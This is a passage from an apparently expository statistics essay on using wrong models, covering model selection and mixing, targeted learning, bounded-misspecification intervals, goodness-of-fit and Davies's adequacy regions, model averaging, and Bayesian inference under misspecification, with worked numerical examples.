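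If the extra parameter is really zero, an analyst using AIC includes it about 16 percent of the time, however large the sample. With BIC the rate is about 3 percent with 100 readings and 0.9 percent with 1,000, and it keeps falling as the sample grows. That is an advantage if one of the models is true. When the small model is false, though, BIC's higher threshold can make estimates worse. In the parabola example the quadratic becomes the better choice at 180 readings, but AIC selects the line more often than not until about 360, and BIC until about 1,290.

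Hjort's theory lets us compare such rules for any problem with one extra parameter. The table below gives the error that the choice of model adds, as a multiple of the larger model's extra variance. A value above 1 means the analyst would have done better using the larger model regardless of Z. The columns show the true departure in standard errors.

| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
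| Always the small model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Always the large model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large model if Z² > 1 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| AIC | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| Test at the 5% level | 0.28 | 1.26 | 2.44 | 1.95 | 1.21 |
| BIC with 100 readings | 0.20 | 1.25 | 2.73 | 2.34 | 1.35 |
| Mixture of both estimates | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

The strict rules do well when the small model is almost exactly right and badly when it is off by two or three standard errors. For BIC, the worst case gets worse without limit as n grows. The mixture in the last row averages the two models' estimates instead of choosing between them. It gives the large model's estimate a weight of Z²/(1 + Z²) and the small model's estimate the rest, so the weights change smoothly with Z. Hjort recommends it as a practical solution, and the results in the table support this unless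 the analyst has good reason to think that the departure is tiny. He also objects that AIC and BIC ignore what the analyst wants to estimate, which matters once there are several extra parameters.

The blog post *Another view of the 'nearly true' model* uses the same arithmetic to argue for more caution. When the two estimates have equal mean squared error, most people would probably prefer the unbiased one. But a test based on the difference between them has so little power that an analyst who relied on it would usually choose the biased one. Looking for a better test may not help, because the misspecification can lie in the direction that this test detects best.

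### Borrowing from a wrong line

Mixing can also help when we want an estimate for each person. Hector (2026), in *How useful is a wrong model?*, considers people with one noisy outcome each, and a straight line (or a regression with several inputs) that describes their true means only roughly. The proposed estimate for each person is a weighted average of that person's own outcome and the value on the line. The best weight for the line is

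σ² / (σ² + D),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and D is roughly the average squared gap between the true means and the best line. With this weight, the total mean squared error is lower than with the outcomes alone or the line alone, unless the line is exactly right. If D equals σ², for example, the two are equally bad and mixing them cuts the error almost in half, provided that the line has few coefficients.

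The data determine only the sum σ² + D, since a point may be far from the line because of noise or misfit. Hector has the analyst judge what share of the people the line fits well, then estimates σ² from the corresponding quantile of the squared residuals. In one simulation with 30 observations, the total squared error was 32.9 for the line, 30.0 for the raw outcomes and 20.2 for the mixture. In another, the line fitted only about a third of the observations but the analyst assumed half. The mixture's error was then 43.4, worse than the 30.0 for the raw outcomes. With the correct share, it was 27.4.

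Hector also applied the method to the calories that 33 Fitbit users burned per day, and it gave the line a weight of 0.615. This is weak evidence about how well the line fits. If the line is perfect and the errors are normal, the median squared residual is about 0.45σ², so the rule would typically give the line a weight of about 0.45. In most of the simulations, the intervals' coverage fell for people whose true means were far from the line. For the Fitbit data, Hector calculated intervals only for users with no estimated misfit.

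### The case for a model that contains the truth

Coyle, Hejazi and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting Learning*, object to this way of thinking. In their view, Box's slogan is "not a license for bias", because an analyst who doesn't already know a good deal about the population can only assert that a false model's bias is small enough to ignore. They think a statistical model should include only what people know, such as that the participants are independent or that a coin toss decided who got the treatment, so that it is large enough to contain the truth. Mark van der Laan and his colleagues have developed this approach, called *targeted learning*, since 2006.

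An analyst first defines the target without reference to any regression formula. Let A be 1 for people who get a treatment and 0 for the others, let W be their background variables, and let Q(a, w) be the average outcome among people with A = a and W = w. The target is the average of Q(1, W) − Q(0, W) over the population. The analyst then estimates Q with machine learning, usually with the Super Learner, which fits many algorithms, tests them on held-out data, and picks the best one or the best weighted combination.

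Plugging this estimate of Q into the formula for the target leaves too much bias in the one average we want, because the algorithms balance bias against variance for the whole function Q. *Targeted maximum likelihood* therefore adds a correction. For a numerical outcome, a simple version works as follows.

1. Estimate Q, and also g(w), the probability that a person with background w gets the treatment.
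2. Set H to 1/g(W) for each treated person and to −1/(1 − g(W)) for each untreated person.
3. Regress the residuals, Y − Q(A, W), on H without an intercept, and call the coefficient ε.
4. Add ε/g(w) to Q(1, w), subtract ε/(1 − g(w)) from Q(0, w), and average the difference between the two.

Suppose half the patients have a mild illness (W = 0) and half a severe one (W = 1), and that doctors treat 20 percent of the mild cases and 80 percent of the severe ones. The average outcome is A + 2W, so the treatment effect is 1. An algorithm that shrinks the effect of severity by half might fit 0.2 + 1.6A + W. This matches the average outcomes of the treated and of the untreated, but its treatment effect of 1.6 includes part of the effect of severity. In step 2, H is 5 for a treated mild case, because only 20 percent of mild cases are treated, and 1.25 for a treated severe case. The regression gives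 ε = −0.096. Multiplying ε by the average of 1/g + 1/(1 − g), which is 6.25, gives a correction of −0.6 and a final estimate of 1.0.

This example uses the exact g. In general, the remaining bias is roughly the product of the error in Q and the error in g, so halving both errors cuts it to a quarter. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and becomes negligible beside the standard error. The analyst can then calculate a valid confidence interval from the estimate's influence function. A wrong parametric model has no such guarantee, because its error never goes to zero. But these convergence rates are also an assumption, and they are hard to achieve with many background variables and a modest sample.

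Another drawback is variance, which grows quickly when some people are unlikely to get the treatment. Suppose a study has two groups of 500 people, and 250 people get the treatment in one group but only 5 in the other. If we assume nothing about how the effects in the two groups are related, the estimate of the average effect has a standard error of about 0.23σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A regression that assumes the same effect in both groups has a standard error of 0.09σ. By Hjort's rule, the regression is more accurate unless the two effects differ by more than about 0.46σ.

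Coyle and colleagues would answer that the regression implicitly extrapolates from one group to the other, and that its short interval understates the uncertainty about the second group. They would report the wide interval, or instead estimate the effect of a treatment policy that the data can support. This is a strong reply when nobody can defend the assumption of similar effects. But if doctors have good reason to expect similar effects, ignoring that knowledge wastes most of the data.

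Their evidence includes a simulation with 100 subjects in which targeted learning had lower bias, lower variance and better coverage than a parametric regression, with barely wider intervals. The simulation used one artificial population in which the regression was heavily biased, so it doesn't show how often that happens. The theory is compatible with Hjort's because it guarantees the lowest possible variance only among estimators whose large-sample errors behave the same under slight changes in the population, and the small model's estimate isn't one of those. A causal reading also requires that W include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which data generally can't test.

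### Enlarging the model by a bounded error

Econometricians often take a middle course by allowing the model to be wrong by no more than a stated amount. *Misspecification in Econometrics* (Armstrong, 2025) begins with an example of what can happen without this allowance. In a regression discontinuity study, everyone above a cut-off gets a treatment, and the analyst fits a line on each side and interprets the jump between them at the cut-off as the effect. In Armstrong's simulated data, the true relation was a smooth curve and the treatment did nothing, but the fitted lines showed a jump of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.096.

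The remedy is to replace the line with

average outcome at x = line + r(x), where |r(x)| ≤ M(x),

and to choose the bound M(x) before looking at the results. Huber's contamination neighbourhood does the same for distributions, with ε as the bound. From the bound, one can calculate the largest bias B that the estimate could have, and the interval becomes

estimate ± (B + 1.96 × standard error).

A slightly shorter interval is also valid, because the bias can't push the estimate up and down at the same time.

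In the parabola example with 100 readings, suppose we are sure that the curvature is at most 1 in either direction. The line's bias at x = 1 is then at most 0.17, and the shorter version of its interval extends 0.50 to each side. The quadratic's interval extends 0.59, so the false line can give a shorter interval that is still honest. If we are only sure that the curvature is at most 2, the line's interval extends 0.66 and the quadratic's is shorter.

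Such adjustments can be small. Local linear regression fits a line only to the observations near the point of interest, and widening that window reduces variance but increases bias. At the width that minimizes the worst-case error, the bias is at most about half a standard error. According to Armstrong, the usual 95 percent interval then covers the truth at least 92.1 percent of the time, and raising the critical value from 1.96 to 2.18 restores 95 percent coverage.

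In other problems the extra width dominates. Suppose 80 percent of the people in a survey answer a question, and half of those who answer say yes. If we assume nothing about the others, the share of the population that would say yes could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

The weak point is the choice of the bound. The data can show that a bound is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough, because a curve can always bend in ways that are too slight or too local to detect. For the same reason, an interval that protects against a large misfit can't be much shorter when the misfit is small, unless the analyst adds an assumption, such as that the curve never falls. Placebo tests, in which the analyst looks for jumps at cut-offs where nothing happened, have the same limitation. In *Discussion*, a comment on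 Armstrong's review, Kaido also regards how far to enlarge the model as a central question. Kaido adds that economists rarely report formal specification tests in recent empirical work, and that for one class of models the existing tests often miss mild misspecification.

One option is to report results for a range of bounds on the bias. In the discontinuity example, the interval excludes zero as long as the bound is below about 0.23. Readers who know the subject may then be able to judge whether the lines could be that far off at the cut-off.

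## Judging whether a model is good enough

An analyst who has bounded a model's error still has to decide whether the model is close enough to use. Most people's first idea is to test it against the data.

### What a goodness-of-fit test can tell

A *goodness-of-fit test* sums up the mismatch between data and model in one number, and rejects the model if samples from it would rarely show a mismatch that large. For counts, the usual number is

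Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

added up over the categories.

Suppose we model a coin as fair, but it really lands heads 50.1 percent of the time. With 100 tosses, a test at the 5 percent level rejects the model about 5 percent of the time, as it would for a perfectly fair coin. With a million tosses it rejects the model about half the time, and with ten million almost always. In all three cases, the coin is fair enough to decide who kicks off a football match. The test measures the evidence against the model being exactly true, which depends heavily on the sample size. Almost no model is exactly true, so with enough data a test will reject almost any model.

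*Frequentist, Bayes, or Other?* (2019) gives an example with over 100,000 measurements of the rate at which soil in the Harvard Forest in Massachusetts exchanges carbon with the air. The logarithm of the rate rises roughly in a straight line with soil temperature, and the typical gap between a reading and the line is 0.67. Adding a quadratic term gives a t-statistic over 100 for that term, so any test would reject the line. But with so many readings, a t-statistic of that size corresponds to shrinking the typical gap by only about 5 percent, to 0.64. The article keeps the line as a good first description of most of the data, with exceptions at very low rates and at high temperatures, so predicting the rate on the hottest days requires a different model.

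A model that passes a test may still be inadequate. Normal data with 1 percent contamination usually pass, although the contamination already makes the standard deviation unreliable. Each test also checks only one aspect of the model. If y equals x² plus noise and the inputs are uniform on (−1, 1), the best line is flat, so a test of its slope misses the dependence on x that a test for curvature would easily detect. Hennig (2020), in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, therefore argues that data can be compatible with particular aspects of a model, but not with the model as a whole. He adds that no data could rule out some models, such as one in which the first reading is random and completely determines all the later ones. We can exclude such models only by using knowledge of the subject.

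Davies (2016), in *On p-values*, quotes Huber on what people do after testing a model. If the test rejects the model, they may keep it anyway, modify it or switch to another. If the test doesn't reject it, they act as if it were true, which Huber calls "logically inadmissible". Davies also objects to keeping a whole family of models because one member fits. For example, a test of the Poisson family, a standard model for counts, may find that some Poisson distribution fits, and the analyst then keeps the whole family, including all the members that plainly don't fit.

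### Box's cycle of fitting and criticism

For Box, checking is part of building a model. The analyst proposes a tentative model and analyses the data as if the model were true, then switches from sponsor to critic and examines the residuals. If they show a pattern, the analyst changes the model and repeats the process. Box compares examining the residuals to testing the filtrate after a chemical extraction to see whether anything is left in it.

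His best example of a missing check is a study by Coen, Gomme and Kendall, who had 55 quarterly values of the Financial Times share index and fitted the equation

index = a + b × time + c × (car production six quarters earlier) + d × (commodity prices seven quarters earlier) + error.

The estimates of c and d were highly significant, and the three concluded that car production and commodity prices could predict share prices more than a year ahead. When Box and Paul Newbold allowed for the correlation between successive errors, both effects disappeared, and the current share price alone gave much better forecasts.

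The textbook standard error treats the 55 quarters as independent observations. In a long series, if successive errors have correlation φ and successive predictor values have correlation ρ, the true variance of the slope is about (1 + φρ)/(1 − φρ) times the textbook value. With both correlations at 0.9 the factor is 9.5, so the 55 quarters give about as much information about the slope as 6 independent observations would. Two slowly drifting series often seem to move together for a while, and 6 observations are too few to rule out coincidence. A plot of each residual against the previous one would have shown that the errors were correlated.

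Repeating the cycle can also make a model simpler. In another of Box's examples, each of 48 animals received one of three poisons and one of four treatments, and the longest survival time was about seven times the shortest. Survival times varied more in groups with longer average survival, and the treatments seemed to work differently for different poisons. Both complications disappeared when the analysts used one divided by the survival time instead. This change made the comparison of the poisons as precise as the original analysis would have been with almost three times as many animals.

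But residuals don't reveal everything, partly because maximum likelihood chooses parameters that make them look as much like pure noise as possible, even when the model is wrong. Box worried most about harmful departures that are also hard to see, such as the slightly heavy tails that make Bartlett's test for equal variances unreliable. Suppose ten groups have equal variances and their errors follow a t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, in the middle of the range that Jeffreys found for careful measurements. Estimates of the variance then scatter more than the test assumes, and in large samples its false-alarm rate is about 49 percent instead of 5. Yet few people would notice the heavy tails, since 100 readings contain on average only one more than three standard deviations out, compared with 0.3 for normal data. Box therefore advises using a robust comparison of variances from the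 start, rather than testing for normality and using Bartlett's test if the data pass.

### Davies's adequate models

Davies calls a model an *adequate approximation* to the data if typical samples from it look like the data. This criterion replaces the question of whether the model is true. "Model" here means a single distribution, such as the normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, because only a single distribution can generate samples.

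Davies (2011), in *Approximation and Approximation Regions*, describes the test of a model's adequacy as a game. We hide the real sample among 999 samples generated from the model, then pick out the 950 that look most typical. The model is adequate if the real sample is one of the 950.

To do this by calculation, we have to define "look like". Davies's main example is 27 measurements of the copper in a sample of drinking water, in milligrams per litre. They run from 1.70 to 2.21, with an average of 2.016 and a standard deviation of 0.116. For each pair of values μ and σ, he makes four checks. The table shows the checks for μ = 2.008 and σ = 0.110, each with its p-value, which is the share of samples from that model that would look at least as unusual as the measurements.

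| Check | What it measures | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Distance of the sample average from μ, in standard errors | 0.72 |
| Spread | Sum of squared distances from μ, divided by σ² | 0.68 |
| Extreme reading | Largest distance of any reading from μ, divided by σ | 0.12 |
| Shape | Kuiper distance between the sample's distribution and the model's | 0.97 |

The Kuiper distance is the largest amount by which the sample's cumulative distribution rises above the model's, plus the largest amount by which it falls below. The lowest reading, 1.70, is 2.8σ below μ, but about 12 percent of normal samples of this size contain a reading at least that far from μ, so the pair passes. A pair with μ = 2.10 and σ = 0.116 fails because the sample average is 3.8 standard errors below μ.

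Davies sets the limits so that a sample from the model passes all four checks 90 percent of the time. The pairs that pass form the *approximation region*. The values of μ in it run from 1.945 to 2.087, while the usual 90 percent confidence interval runs from 1.978 to 2.054. Davies's range is nearly twice as wide because each check has to be looser for a sample to pass all four 90 percent of the time, and because the region includes pairs with a large σ, for which the average of 27 readings is less precise.

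### Why a small region is not a precise answer

If the lowest reading had been 1.5 instead of 1.70, the region would be smaller. At 1.267 it would contain only the pair μ = 1.9812 and σ = 0.2161, and below that it would be empty. A reading of 1.267 passes the check on the extreme reading only if σ is large. But the other 26 readings have a standard deviation of only about 0.10, so if σ were much larger than 0.216, their distribution would be too narrow to pass the check on shape.

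If the data really are normal, the region contains the true μ and σ 90 percent of the time, so it is technically a confidence region. Davies interprets a shrinking region to mean that fewer and fewer normal distributions fit the data, until none does. People usually take a small confidence region to mean a precise estimate, but on that interpretation we would know the mean and standard deviation exactly if the reading were 1.267, and know nothing about them if it were slightly lower.

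The usual confidence interval does not provide this warning. With the reading at 1.267, the interval only widens, to about 1.94–2.06. It can never be empty, because the calculation assumes that some normal distribution is right.

Davies also supposes that the legal limit for copper is 2.1 and tests whether the true amount could be that high. The usual t-test gives a p-value of 0.0004, which is strong evidence that the water is within the limit. If the lowest reading were 0.7 instead of 1.70, this outlier would more than double the standard deviation and raise the p-value to 0.015, even though a lower reading hardly suggests more copper. The p-value from the approximation region would instead fall from 0.045 to 0.0002, because normal distributions with a mean of 2.1 fit the altered data very badly. A small p-value of this kind can come from a wrong mean or a wrong shape, so the fall isn't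 better evidence that the water is safe, and the analyst has to look at which check failed.

For data with outliers, Davies prefers to drop the normal family. He identifies the amount of copper with an M-estimate and considers all distributions close enough to the data. The amount then ranges from 1.964 to 2.067, and this range would be the same even if the lowest reading were zero.

### Which features count, and how closely

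A model can pass one check and fail another. Davies uses data on how many semesters 258 German students took to finish their studies. Many gamma distributions (a family of skewed curves for positive quantities) are adequate if we check only the mean and standard deviation, but none is adequate if we compare the whole histogram. Davies (2024), in *Statistics*, fits normal distributions to the same kind of data, using checks that rely on the median instead of the mean. Some pass, but the one with the data's own mean and standard deviation, which is essentially the maximum-likelihood fit, does not.

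Some features of the data should never count against a model, such as rounding, which strictly rules out every continuous model. Tukey, who welcomed Davies's approach, expected that deciding which features to ignore would take thought and debate.

The approach still has the problem of the coin, because the limits for the checks also tighten as the sample grows. To get around this, Bruce Lindsay and Jiawei Liu suggested drawing random subsamples of different sizes and finding the largest size at which the model is still adequate half the time. In one of Davies's examples, no gamma distribution was adequate for 189 readings, however lenient the level, but subsamples of about 40 passed half the time. This subsample size measures the misfit itself much better than a p-value does, but we still can't tell from it whether a model that passes half the time with 40 readings is good enough for the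 job.

Hennig proposes calling two distributions *interpretatively equivalent* for a researcher if they would lead to the same conclusion about the subject. Suppose a treatment changes blood pressure by amounts that are symmetrical around zero. The researcher will conclude that it doesn't work, whether the changes are normally distributed or have very heavy tails, so those distributions are equivalent. Now suppose 1 percent of the recorded changes are +100 and the rest average −1.01. The overall mean is still about zero, but if the +100s are recording errors, the treatment lowers blood pressure, so this distribution isn't equivalent to the symmetrical ones.

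The same idea helps with large samples. If a change of less than 2 points makes no difference to patients, we should test whether the data rule out changes smaller than 2 points, rather than whether they rule out a change of exactly zero.

### Many adequate models

A Laplace distribution fits the copper data about as well as a normal one, with maximised log-likelihoods of 20.1 and 20.3. But the Laplace model's estimate of the centre is the median, 2.03, and its 90 percent interval is about 2.00 to 2.06, roughly a quarter shorter than the normal model's.

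Other shapes can make the interval far shorter. One example gathers the bell curve's probability into a comb of narrow peaks, 0.05 apart and each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The large-sample standard error of the location is then about a tenth as large, because a slight shift moves many readings off the peaks. All this extra precision comes from the peaks, which nobody has any reason to believe in. Yet the cumulative distribution hardly changes, so with 27 readings Davies's four checks would rarely tell the comb from the bell curve. A test designed to look for these particular peaks often could, but few analysts would think to run one.

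Davies concludes that the problem is "ill-posed" for methods that use the density, such as maximum likelihood and Bayesian inference, unless the analyst restricts the candidates to what Tukey called bland models. The normal distribution is bland in that, among all distributions with a given variance, it makes the location hardest to estimate, so assuming it adds the least precision to the estimate. This seems a better reason for using it than the belief that errors are normal.

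In regression, rival models can disagree about which inputs matter. *Frequentist, Bayes, or Other?* reanalyses data on 67 men with prostate cancer, with eight possible predictors of the level of an antigen in the blood. Each predictor can be included or left out, which gives 256 linear models. The lasso, a method that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, keeps four predictors, including tumour volume. Removing tumour volume from any of the good models lowers the log-likelihood by more than 10, while removing any one of the other three from the lasso's model lowers it by less than 3.1. The article concludes that the evidence is strong for tumour volume and weak for the rest, although two of the other three have p-values of 0.017.

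The p-values and the likelihoods are broadly consistent, since a fall of 3.1 in the log-likelihood corresponds to a p-value of about 0.013. The disagreement is about how much evidence is enough. But the p-value of 0.017 treats the other predictors as fixed in advance, when the lasso chose them from the same data. Someone who saw only the final model wouldn't know how many other models were nearly as good.

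Hennig uses the statistician Leo Breiman's phrase for this, the "multiplicity of good models". It also occurs among neural networks with equal test scores.

### What to do about the word "one"

One response is to choose the simplest adequate model, which works well if "simple" means something that matters for the purpose. Davies and Arne Kovac wanted to know how many peaks the curve underlying X-ray measurements of thin films had. They looked for the curve with the fewest peaks whose residuals still looked like noise on every stretch of the data. An ordinary smooth curve can fail this test badly. In the 2011 example, the scaled sum of its residuals should have stayed below 33 on every stretch, but on one it was 363. The procedure finds the minimum number of peaks the data require, and the real curve may have more.

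Choosing by overall fit is less reliable, because a single data point can determine the choice. *Frequentist, Bayes, or Other?* simulates 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes from a simple logistic model. The right model scores slightly better on Akaike's criterion than a more complicated one. Adding one very unlikely point makes the complicated model score much better, although the two models' predictions are still almost identical.

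Another response is *model averaging*. If model k has weight wₖ, estimate mₖ and variance Vₖ, the combined estimate is m = Σ wₖmₖ, and its uncertainty is usually calculated as

Σ wₖ [Vₖ + (mₖ − m)²].

The second term in the brackets adds the disagreement between the models. If we weight the two copper models by their likelihoods, the normal gets 0.55 and the Laplace 0.45. The combined estimate is 2.022 with a standard error of 0.021, and the disagreement accounts for about a tenth of the variance.

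Reporting a weighted combination of the models is more honest than reporting either one alone, but the result depends on which models are on the list. The copper readings are all rounded to hundredths, so a comb-shaped distribution with a narrow peak at every hundredth fits them well. Each time we halve the width of the peaks, the likelihood of each reading doubles, so the likelihood of all 27 together is multiplied by about 134 million. With narrow enough peaks, the comb would get almost all the weight.

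Weights must also add up to one, even though any number of models can be adequate at once. Davies pointed out that if a normal distribution with mean 0 is a good approximation, so is one with mean 0.0000000001, and it makes no sense to divide probability between them. If a near-copy of the normal model were added to the list, the two would have a combined weight of about 0.71, up from 0.55 for the normal model alone, without any new evidence.

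The third option is to report how results vary across models. *Frequentist, Bayes, or Other?* describes a study of ozone damage to leaves in American forests that compared many models without selecting one. The good models all included measures of ozone and moisture, and it mattered little which measure of ozone they used. Some conditions clearly made damage unlikely, but no model gave a probability of damage much above 0.7. The researchers could therefore say when damage was unlikely, but not when to expect it, without having to choose a model.

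Mark van der Laan, the founder of targeted learning, objects to this style of work. He argues that statisticians can do whatever they want if they give up the requirement that a model be true, and that a model with no assumptions is always true anyway. The article replies that in these examples there is no exact population for a model to be true of. Forests and patients change over time, and nobody can say exactly which ones the conclusions cover. This is a fair point about the population, but it doesn't address his concern that statisticians could do whatever they want. An analyst who reports many models can still leave out the inconvenient ones, so it helps to fix the list of candidate models in advance.

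When the models disagree about something that matters, reporting the spread of their results seems the best default. If they agree, one simple model is easier to explain and loses little. Someone who has to act, such as an official deciding whether to close a well, can reach a decision without choosing a single model. For example, if the limit is 2.1, the normal and Laplace intervals for copper lead to the same decision.

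### Useful for what, and is that a kind of truth?

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) calls a model *adequate for a purpose* in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surges, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. The model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their normal methods, would almost always predict correctly whether the water at certain places will exceed a dangerous level within 48 hours.

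On this definition, adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model matches the world. Very accurate equations may be useless for explaining a phenomenon if they are too complicated for anyone to see why it happens. A simplification may be harmless with good starting data but amplify the errors in poor data. Large errors in two parts of a model may cancel out, so a model with bad parts can still be adequate.

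The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that we often can't find out whether a model is adequate for a purpose, such as predicting long-term climate changes to within a stated margin. Parker replies that we can then assess it for an easier purpose, such as showing which changes are possible. That is sensible, but a model that is adequate for the easier purpose may not help the people who wanted the prediction.

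Parker's forecasters don't need a true model, but they succeed only if they are right about the water. Mayo makes this link between adequacy and truth explicit in *All Models Are False* (2018), where she considers a model adequate if it leads people to true or approximately true answers. In statistics, she adds, the model must let people control and assess how well they have tested a proposed answer.

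Hennig is more sceptical and thinks it is a category error to ask whether a mathematical model is true, since models are tools for thinking and communicating. In his view, we temporarily treat reality as if it behaved like the model, and judge the model by how well it serves its purpose. He is agnostic about whether a model's success shows that reality does behave that way.

Yet one of Hennig's own examples seems to assume that there is some truth. A company sends its sales staff to a seminar together, and sales rise. The company may conclude from a standard test that the instructor caused the rise, when the staff actually learned from talking to each other. Hennig uses this to show how dependence between people can make a test misleading. But the test can be misleading only if there is a fact about whether the instructor helped. The company could find out by having the same instructor teach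 each person alone.

Davies, whom Hennig quotes on the copper data, believes that there is a true amount of copper in the water, but not that there is a true value of the model parameter μ. So we can ask a question that has a true answer without assuming that the model is true. For a few purposes, we don't even need a true answer. If we want to compress a data set by replacing each point with the nearest of ten centres, we can judge the result by the average squared distance between the points and their centres.

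This makes usefulness easy to judge when the answer soon becomes known, as with a storm surge, and much harder when it doesn't. Parker discusses a model that planners used to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century under several climate change scenarios. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so nobody could test the predictions directly. The evaluators checked whether the model reproduced damaging water levels in past years and whether experts found its responses to changes in the dikes plausible. They concluded that it was fit for its purpose but, as Parker notes, didn't explain why passing these checks was enough.

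## Bayesian inference with a wrong model

Model averaging divides probability among several models. Bayesian inference does the same for the values of a parameter. It starts from a *prior*, π(θ), which describes how plausible each value is before the data arrive. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under each value. Their product, rescaled to a total of 1, is the *posterior*:

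π(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) × f_θ(x₁) × … × f_θ(xₙ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 seems equally plausible, and that ten tosses of a coin then give seven heads. The posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. It peaks at 0.7 and puts 95 percent of its probability between 0.39 and 0.89.

These probabilities rest on the assumption that some member of the model produced the data. Even when none did, the calculation gives an answer that becomes more definite as data accumulate.

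### Where the posterior settles

In large samples, the likelihood of θ is roughly proportional to exp(−nD(g, f_θ)), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If one value of θ has a divergence 0.01 larger than another's, 1,000 observations make its likelihood about 22,000 times smaller. The posterior therefore concentrates at the pseudo-true parameter θ*, to which the maximum likelihood estimate also converges. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this result to Berk in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that, under regularity conditions, the posterior also becomes normal, with variance 1/(nJ).

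That is the textbook variance, but the estimate's actual variance is the sandwich variance, K/(nJ²). In the earlier example, where the model fixes the variance at 1 but the true value is 4, 95 percent posterior intervals cover the true mean only about 67 percent of the time. More data reduces the prior's influence but does not correct this error.

A posterior can also put nearly all its probability on an arbitrary choice. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a model that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, for a coin that is really fair. The two values are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the odds start even, then after 55 heads and 45 tails they are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A fair coin gives a split at least that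 uneven in 37 percent of runs of 100 tosses.

### Changing the model or changing the procedure

Box thought that the remedy was a better model. His example was Charles Darwin's comparison of 15 pairs of plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The cross-fertilised plants were taller by 20.93 eighths of an inch on average, with a standard error of 9.75. To allow for errors that aren't normal, Box used the densities

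f(y) ∝ exp(−c |(y − θ)/σ|^(2/(1+β))),

where c depends only on β, which controls the weight of the tails. At β = 0 the errors are normal, at β = 1 they are Laplace, and as β approaches −1 they become uniform. With flat priors on θ and log σ, Darwin's 15 differences give the following results.

| Shape of the errors | Peak of the posterior for θ | Probability that θ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 23% |
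| Normal | 20.9 | 2.5% |
| Laplace | 24 | 0.1% |

The t-test does not reveal this. Box notes that its significance level for these data is 2.5 percent with normal errors and 2.4 percent with uniform ones. The test uses the same statistic whatever the shape of the error distribution, and the chance of exceeding a given value hardly changes. The posterior, however, depends on the middle of the range under uniform errors and on the median under Laplace errors, so the conclusion about the plants can change a lot.

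Box then gave β its own prior. Even when he treated all values from −1 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior for θ moved only moderately away from the normal model's answer, because the 15 differences, though few, were evidence against the nearly uniform shapes that had caused most of the disagreement.

He also tried a model in which each reading has a 5 percent chance of being bad, and a bad reading's error has a standard deviation k times as large. The posterior is then a weighted sum over every way of dividing the readings into good and bad. Darwin's data include two large negative differences, −67 and −48, and without them the average rises from 21 to 33. Before we look at the data, it is 361 times more probable that no reading is bad than that only these two are. Afterwards, it is only 2.4 times more probable with k = 5, or 2.9 times with k = 3. The choice of k matters little, as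 Box says, but the assumed rate of bad readings matters more. If the rate were 10 percent and k = 5, it would be 1.8 times more probable that only these two readings are bad than that none are.

Box favored this approach partly because it makes assumptions explicit. People who trim extreme readings must believe that real errors have heavy tails, and he wanted them to state that belief as a prior so that others could compare it with data. His student Gina Chen found priors whose posterior means closely reproduce many M-estimates and trimmed means. Once people agree on such a prior for a simple average, they can use it in regression too.

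Tukey preferred to change the procedure by trimming extreme readings or pulling them in. According to Huber, Tukey and Box argued about this at a meeting in 1978, where Box said that he had invented the term robustness and could define it as he pleased. Box thought robustness should come from a proper model and not from tampering with the data, but he did not say how to choose the model.

Huber regards that gap as serious. He argues that Bayesian statistics is "congenitally unable to separate the model, the underlying true situation, and the statistical procedure", because it treats the model as exactly true and then uses the procedure that is best for it. Adding a parameter or two to the model doesn't guarantee robustness. In Box's own family, for example, a reading's influence on the estimate is proportional to −f′/f, which for any fixed β below 1 still grows without limit as the reading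 moves away from the estimate.

Huber proposes a rule for choosing the model. The posterior's peak solves

π′(θ)/π(θ) + Σ f_θ′(xᵢ)/f_θ(xᵢ) = 0,

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to θ. The prior enters this equation much like one more observation, so both ratios should be bounded, and as tightly as the analyst's knowledge allows. Usually this means choosing the prior and the error distribution that are *least informative*, in the sense of having the smallest Fisher information, among those the analyst considers possible.

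For the centre of a nearly normal population, the least informative error distribution is the least favourable one from Huber's earlier game. If we use it as the model with a flat prior, the posterior peaks exactly at his clipped estimate, so in this problem changing the model and changing the procedure give the same estimate. The posterior variance is also larger than the estimate's actual variance when the data are exactly normal. If the model allows for 10 percent contamination, n times the posterior variance is then 1.34, compared with 1.08 for the estimate's actual variance and 1.49 for its worst case.

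The agreement doesn't extend to every robust procedure. To match Hampel's function, which gives very distant readings no weight, a Bayesian model would need a density whose tails level off above zero. Such a density has infinite total probability, so no Bayesian model produces that estimate. Huber also concedes that his recipe is hard to apply beyond the location problem.

### A regression in which standard Bayes fails

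Robust models mostly guard against readings that lie too far out. Grünwald and van Ommen found a failure caused by readings that fit too well. They simulated an outcome that depends on the first four of 50 predictors,

Y = 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

and analysed it with linear models that use the first p predictors, where p runs from 0 to 50. They put a prior on p as well as on the coefficients and the noise variance.

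In one version the noise variance was 1/40 everywhere, as the models assumed. In the other, a coin toss decided whether each point was easy or noisy. At an easy point all the predictors and the outcome were zero. At a noisy point the noise variance was 1/20, so the average was still 1/40. The models still contained the true regression function, and only their assumption of constant noise was false.

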